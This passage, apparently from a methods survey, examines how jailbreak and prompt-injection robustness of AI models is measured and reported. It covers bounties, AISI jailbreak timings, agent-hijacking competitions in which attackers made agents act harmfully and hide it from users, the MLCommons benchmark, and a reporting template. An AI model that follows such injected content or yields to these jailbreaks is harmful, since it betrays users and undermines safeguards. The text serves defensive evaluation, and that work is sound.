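Pay is one likely reason. The 2025 bounty paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Skilled attackers can often earn more elsewhere, and someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it. Participants also have a reason to stop once they qualify for payment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

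Total hours don't show how the effort was distributed. The distribution matters because a hundred people who each try for an hour will mostly repeat the same first ideas, while one person who works for a hundred hours can build on what failed. The 183 active participants in 2025 worked about 26 hours each on average. In the later bounty, the four universal attacks on the old design took an average of 27 hours, by their finders' own estimates. Many people in the earlier bounty may therefore have given up before spending as long as a successful attack tends to take.

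The estimated hours may include automated activity. The estimate is based on five-minute periods in which an account was active, and participants sent the production system about 114 queries per hour, which suggests that some used scripts. As with other adaptive attacks, the rule of three does not apply to the queries.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts attack leading models and records how long they take. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

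The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours mentioned earlier comes from tests in which an AISI expert attacked two models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the second. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, described the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but only the 7 hours include time spent developing an attack. If someone published the new attack, others might also break the second model in minutes until its developer fixed the weakness. Each figure also comes from a single test, so nobody knows how much it would vary with another expert.

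More recent results are similar in scale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. CNAS also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, which says AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

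The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 came from requests about cyberattacks rather than biology, and the attackers had better tools than in the earlier seven-hour test. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A new tool of this kind can reduce the hours needed to break a model even if its safeguards stay the same, so the drop from seven hours to six does not mean that defences had stopped improving.

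The type of request can matter as much as the model. Davies puts the time needed to break a model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers concentrate their filters on the most dangerous topics, so a single figure for a whole model would be misleading. Models with public parameters were about 15 times easier to break, because an attacker can remove the refusal training and run the model without any filters.

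Skill and inside knowledge also affect the result. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Anthropic reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences and built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. An outsider would have to learn about those defences first. The institutes' times are therefore most useful as estimates of how long a well-prepared attacker would need.

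### Where people and programs disagree

AISI's experts needed only hours to jailbreak Claude Fable 5, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 in query costs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the leaderboard figure covers only a pool of static attacks, whereas experts adapt their attacks.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an automated study, supports the same conclusion. It ran four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. These successes were on individual requests, and succeeding on one request is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. The studies also used different requests and judges, and a provider can change a closed model's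 filters between tests.

Human and automated attacks give more consistent results on which systems are weak. Like FAR.AI, AISI found that basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to break. In the prompt injection competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than an automated search, even though they also had to let the agent finish the user's task and the search did not. The strongest attackers now combine manual and automated methods, as the experts who broke the two-stage system did.

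### Public competitions on prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan organised with AISI, CAISI and several AI companies. Participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or a web page. They had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user in its final reply. The prize fund was $40,000. The organisers concealed the models' names and presented the models to each participant in a random order.

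The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of attempts, whereas ASR as defined earlier is a share of requests. The rates are much higher when measured by scenario. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

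Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so they cannot bound what a skilled attacker would achieve. One person supplied all 63 examples of the most versatile attack template, which worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

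More capable models were not reliably more robust. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31. Attacks therefore tended to succeed slightly less often on more capable models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a fairly strong relationship and none. AISI found a similarly weak correlation (R² = 0.097) in data from an earlier Gray Swan challenge, in which people also competed for money to break AI agents (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025).

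Capability and robustness are only weakly related. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were also more robust. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models, while AISI attributes it to how much effort each company puts into safeguards. Both explanations fit the data, but neither study isolates the cause.

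The organisers then replayed against every model 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, an extreme case of the bias in test sets built from attacks on other models.

Most models in the competition ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not match those of finished products. Later events may reflect those products more closely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat competitions up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents in their deployed form.

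### Evidence from systems in use

Once a system is in use, its developer can learn from real attackers through bounty reports, monitoring and published incidents. These records cannot give a failure rate, because they leave out both the attacks that nobody noticed and the number of attempts. If a developer confirms *k* successful attacks, detects a share *d* of all successes, and faces *N* attempts, the true success rate is

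*k* / (*d* × *N*).

Suppose the developer confirms 12 successes in a month. The success rate would be 0.24% if there were 10,000 attempts and monitoring caught half the successes, but 24% if there were 1,000 attempts and monitoring caught one success in twenty.

A filter's log records only what the filter flagged, so it is of little use for estimating how many attacks were missed. Anthropic's production filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, an unknown mixture of attacks and harmless requests. A fall in that share could mean fewer attacks, fewer false alarms or attackers who had learned to avoid the filter. Reviewers could look for missed attacks in a random sample of unflagged conversations, but successful attacks may be too rare to appear in it.

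A second detector that works differently from the filter can catch some of what the filter misses. OpenAI combines refusal training and filters with offline detection, which looks for misuse after it happens. Attackers who get past every layer are still missing from the records of detected misuse. Reports on banned accounts also miss these attackers, and they include people who misused a model without needing a jailbreak.

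OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on offline tests and on jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Comparing misuse reports for the two models could not support this claim, because the newer model may attract more attackers and different ones.

Published incidents often lack an agreed account of what happened. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. CNAS reports that the government relied on what it called a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described a possible narrow jailbreak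 supported only by "verbal evidence". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a claim by an AI hacker that Anthropic also rejected, so any count of Fable 5 jailbreaks that month would depend on which accounts were accepted.

After restoring the model, Anthropic opened a public channel for jailbreak reports and proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The same output can score differently over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it. A count of incidents therefore combines jailbreaks of very different severity.

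Incidents are more useful for showing that a failure is possible. A single reproducible jailbreak refutes a claim that none exists, however many attempts it took to find. CNAS recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. Doing so would settle disputes like the one over Fable 5 much faster.

Testing live systems also reveals faults that a laboratory copy may not have. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking whether the final fix worked. Only real traffic can show how a defence affects ordinary users. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber filters to block more borderline requests than earlier models' filters did, and says this also blocks some legitimate security work.

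## How to report robustness so that results can be compared

Developers publish many robustness figures, but readers can rarely compare them across companies. The table shows three prompt injection results from earlier sections.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Stored attacks that Gray Swan had collected | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Automated attacks that adapted between attempts, in coding environments | 10 | 33.6% |
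| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 16 cooperating AI agents, with protections outside the model switched off | 320 | 34% |

Astra has the lowest rate, but the table does not show that it is the most robust. OpenAI replayed stored attacks, while the attackers in the other two tests adapted theirs as they went. The attackers also had different goals and different numbers of attempts. Google's researchers tested a model without the outer protections that a customer would normally have.

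Comparisons are sounder within a single test than across tests, for example between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same stored attacks, or between Opus 4.5's results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

Developers report different kinds of quantities for jailbreak robustness. OpenAI gives the share of requests that Astra refused, while Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5 gives the time AISI needed to develop a jailbreak. These results can't be compared directly because a refusal rate can't be converted into hours of expert work.

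### Four recommendations for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend four steps to anyone who wants to compare attack success rates:

1. Define what the test measures, including what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do.
2. Check that the quantities are comparable and that a difference between them would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that a model which complied with each test request really would meet the definition of success.
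4. Report the judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak, and correct the rates if the errors differ much.

The three results in the table fail the second step, and better statistics could not fix that. Often nobody can fix such problems afterwards, because the testers kept only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the available logs were not detailed enough. If testers record the outcome of every attempt, others can recalculate the rate under a different counting rule.

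The fourth step is to report settings that may look unimportant, such as the limit on reply length. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding from HarmBench's developers that measured attack success rates fall as the target model writes longer replies. They suggest that judges may make different errors on long and short replies. If so, two testers who set different length limits could get different rates for the same model.

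These recommendations apply only to tests meant to produce a rate. A red team that wants to show that a failure is possible needs only one working example and can skip most of them.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to specify the whole procedure in advance. The benchmark sends each harmful request to a model twice with the same settings, once unmodified and once rewritten by a jailbreak, so that the difference between the two results measures the jailbreak's effect.

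The test uses 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, and eight models with public parameters. MLCommons implemented twelve published jailbreaks but left one out of the results because its judge could not handle the replies to it. Each attack is a single message and does not adapt to the model.

The judge, a set of language models, gives most replies two scores from 0 to 2. One measures whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gives real help. A reply is unsafe if either score is 2, except that only the score for help counts for privacy and sexual content. A reply that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it can count as unsafe, although FAR.AI's graders, which look for harmful detail, would not count it. This difference alone is enough reason not to compare the two organisations' success rates.

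The benchmark reports three quantities:

baseline unsafe rate = unsafe replies without an attack / all replies without an attack

ASR = unsafe replies under attack / all replies under attack

Resilience Gap = ASR − baseline unsafe rate.

This ASR is a share of replies, whereas ASR as defined earlier is a share of base requests. It averages over the eleven jailbreaks, so it does not measure how many requests an attacker could succeed on by trying them all.

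MLCommons also gives each model a grade with and without attacks. It divides the model's unsafe rate *S* by the rate *S*ᵣ of a reference model, the second-best of the three smaller models when tested without attacks:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S*/*S*ᵣ at most 0.5 |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

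If the reference model's rate of unsafe replies is 10%, a model with a rate of 12% gets a Good and one with a rate of 20% gets a Fair. A different reference could change every grade except Excellent. To get an Excellent without attacks, a model must give no unsafe replies to the 264 prompts, because a single one would make its rate 0.4%, above the 0.1% limit. Even with no unsafe replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

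### What the benchmark found

The table gives the unsafe rates for four of the eleven categories and for all of them together, averaged over the eight models.

| Category | Without attack | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
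| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps tended to be largest for requests that models usually refused when they were worded plainly. Jailbreaks based on role-play and ready-made templates had the highest average success rate, 35.7%, followed by those that asked for the answer inside a fixed structure, at 32.8%. Encodings and small changes to the text had much lower rates, 12% to 15%.

The overall gap of 7.57 points describes neither the smaller nor the larger models well. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not attacked. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Maple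 and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The samples without attacks are small, with 192 replies per category (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes means three unsafe replies. MLCommons picked requests that had drawn an unsafe verdict from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, and then favoured those that most models had handled safely. The 11.08% is therefore not an estimate of how often models reply unsafely to harmful requests in general.

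The judge is a bigger problem. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark, where the measured unsafe rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies would give any model an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The 859 labelled replies probably included more borderline cases than the benchmark did. The judge's error rates on the benchmark itself are unknown, so the standard correction for judge error can't be used here.

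A change in the judge's error rates under attack could also look like a Resilience Gap. Suppose 7.7% of replies were truly unsafe both with and without attacks, and the judge missed 16.4% of those. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies without attacks and 13.2% under attack, the measured rates would be about 11% and 19%, close to the published ones, even though the attacks had not made unsafe replies more common. This is an extreme case, but Maple and colleagues say that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so the judge's errors may account for part of the gap. Grading against a reference model cancels only the errors that all the models share.

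MLCommons handles some of these limits well. It publishes the judge's error rates, and it withholds each model's results by category because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for them. It also discloses that one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, helped generate the prompts for one jailbreak, which may have inflated that model's gap.

### What official bodies ask for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to evaluate those models with standardised, up-to-date methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safety measures robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Neither document sets a number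 of attempts, a counting rule or a maximum success rate, so two developers could both comply and still publish figures that are not comparable.

British and American guidance on the subject is advisory. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess them after release. These principles give a developer's argument a clear structure but do not specify a metric.

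The most specific American advice on testing against attacks is in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In CAISI's prompt injection tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average attack success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI therefore recommends testing repeated attempts wherever an attacker could make them. It also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average combines results for tasks as different as sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files.

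In another test, CAISI and British red-teamers developed new attacks on a random selection of the agent's ordinary tasks and tried them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. Because the testers kept development and test tasks separate, 81% is a fair estimate of the success rate on similar tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

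NIST's broader guidance covers robustness in much less detail. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, on setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. But *NIST benchmark reliability*, a public comment on the draft, quotes the draft's statement that it focuses on measuring capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to robustness.

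AI 800-3, a related NIST report on uncertainty, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on the wider population they represent. The same distinction applies to attacks. A tester who repeats an attack many times on 50 requests may get a very precise result for those 50 but learn little about other requests.

International guidance does not cover this subject. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in ten places, including the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) states that safeguard testing and red-teaming are out of scope.

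Two NIST drafts from November 2026 may help a little with comparing results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) proposes shared terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, which would make threat models easier to compare. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, is about uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what people can already do. Uplift matters for robustness because a jailbreak is dangerous only if the reply helps the attacker.

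### A reporting form

Together, these documents and the research suggest what a standard form for reporting robustness should contain, though none of the documents provides one. The right-hand column gives example entries for Gatehouse, an invented filter for a chat assistant, using invented figures.

| Item | Reason to report it | Example: Gatehouse (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | The result applies to one configuration, which may change | Model M, Gatehouse 1.3, standard system prompt, temperature 1; 3–14 November 2026 |
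| Threat model | Other attackers may still succeed | A chat user who knows how the filter works but cannot see its parameters, fine-tune the model or write the start of its reply |
| Requests | Mild or repeated requests distort the rate | 200 different requests about chemical weapons, which two specialists checked against the written policy |
| Attacks and tuning | A weak attack makes a defence look strong | A search attack on the complete system; two people spent three weeks tuning it on 40 other requests and tried 12 settings |
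| Success at several budgets | More attempts break more requests | 1 attempt: 2%; 10 attempts: 7%; 100 attempts: 17% |
| Counting rule | "Success rate" has several meanings | Share of requests with at least one confirmed success, using the setting that did best on the 40 tuning requests |
| Judge errors, by system | Unequal errors can create a false difference | People checked every flagged reply; the judge missed 15% of successful replies with Gatehouse and 10% without it |
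| Confidence intervals | Small samples give imprecise rates | 95% intervals: 0.5–5%, 4–11% and 12–23% |
| Undefended baseline | Shows what the defence adds and whether the attack works | Without Gatehouse: 31%, 74% and 96% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | A system that refuses everything has a success rate of zero | 4.1% of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions, up from 1.2% without Gatehouse |
| Added cost | Buyers have to weigh protection against expense | 9% more computation per reply |
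| Material withheld | Readers should know what they cannot check | Attack prompts and harmful replies; an outside institute has both and may publish its conclusions |

With 100 attempts, the attack broke 34 of the 200 requests, so Gatehouse's worst-case robustness on this set is at most 83%. The form gives no lower bound, because a different attack might break the rest. In the baseline test without the filter, the same attack broke 96% of requests, so its failures against Gatehouse are unlikely to come from a bug that would stop it working on any system.

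Reporting results at several attack budgets lets readers find the figure for the attacker they are worried about. Results can differ widely even between small budgets. In their study of attack settings, Maple and colleagues found that the best version of PAIR broke 24% of requests to Mistral 7B after one round of rewording, 47% after two and 69% after three.

A report should also give the Union Coverage of all the settings tried. As Maple and colleagues point out, this takes little extra computation, because a tester who reports the best setting has already run the others. If all 12 settings together broke 24% of requests with Gatehouse, the report should include that figure along with the number of attempts it took, up to 1,200 per request.

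The judge's misses affect the three budgets differently. The judge catches 85% of successes, so with one attempt per request, dividing the measured 2% by 0.85 gives a corrected rate of about 2.4%. With 100 attempts, the same division would overcorrect, because a broken request may produce several successful replies and the judge needs to catch only one. A careful tester would therefore have people read a random sample of replies to requests that the judge classed as unbroken.

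A single overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of harm. Schwinn and colleagues recommend a separate benchmark for each kind. Gatehouse's 17% covers only chemical weapons. A developer who also tested fraud should report the two results separately.

Suppose one stored attack, tried once per request, succeeds against a rival filter on 5% of requests. That rate is higher than Gatehouse's 2% with one attempt and lower than its 17% with 100, but neither comparison is meaningful. A fair comparison would use the same requests, model, judge and budgets. The attacks would still differ, because a tester has to adapt each one to its target, so the best available option is to give both attackers the same time, tools and information. The form therefore includes the tuning effort as well as the number of attempts.

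### Replication against misuse

A result is easiest to check when the tester publishes the attacks, the harmful replies and the code. But publishing a working jailbreak also helps attackers, especially against models with public parameters, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, the judge's error rates and an overall result for each model. It withholds the jailbreak names, the finished prompts, the code and the models that make up the judge. Approved auditors and researchers can examine this material, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible and considers the worst harm each one could realistically cause.

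Under this approach, MLCommons plans to publish different levels of detail for different topics. For weapons of mass destruction, where a lack of knowledge holds many attackers back, it does not expect to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts said that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons plans to publish them once it can give margins of error.

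The drawback is that outsiders cannot reproduce the 18.65% or test whether the judge caused part of the gap. MLCommons could reduce this problem by publishing a table with one row for each reply, listing the model, the verdict, and code numbers for the request and the jailbreak. Readers could then calculate intervals and count the requests for which at least one jailbreak worked, without seeing any prompts. The table would also reveal which models are weak in which categories, so the rows on weapons might have to stay private.

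Withholding attacks also makes it harder for researchers to rerun strong attacks on new defences (see the section on adapted attacks). For the most dangerous topics, giving a few trusted testers controlled access to the attacks is a reasonable compromise. Prompt injection researchers can often avoid the problem by having the attacker trigger a harmless action, as Google's researchers did.

### Tuning to the test

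A standard test makes results comparable, but developers can train on it. MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks secret for this reason, although version 1.0 of its test took the base requests from a public practice set. MLCommons intends to use a private set in future.

Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, such as a request in code or inside a story. The model's Resilience Gap would shrink or turn negative, but the model would also refuse people who use those formats for harmless reasons. MLCommons says it may test for this separately in future. Testers can already do so by putting harmless questions into the same formats as the attacks. If Gatehouse refused 4.1% of plain chemistry questions but 60% of the same questions inside a story, its low attack success rate would be much less impressive.

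Testers can also keep changing the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to evolve because real attackers do. But each change makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. MLCommons reported an average gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its test and 7.57 in version 1.0. It warns readers not to treat the fall as progress, because the models, requests, jailbreaks and judge all changed. Running a few of the same models through both versions would show how much of the fall came from changes to the test.

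### Models that change after testing

Because providers can change commercial models without notice, the form includes exact versions and dates, but a date only shows when the result held. A developer can keep the result useful by rerunning part of the test after each update and publishing the outcome. NIST (2026) supports a similar approach to security in general, citing a proof related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

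The judge may also change. Schwinn and colleagues note that many testers use commercial models as judges, which makes results from different months hard to compare. Testers who store the replies can later score old and new ones with the same judge.

MLCommons avoided most of these problems by testing only models with public parameters. It also wanted to keep its prompts away from commercial providers, whose terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. Even so, it lost two of its ten chosen models when their hosting company changed its service. Testing only models with public parameters makes the results easier to reproduce but leaves out the leading commercial systems, whose developers still mostly choose for themselves how to test and report robustness.
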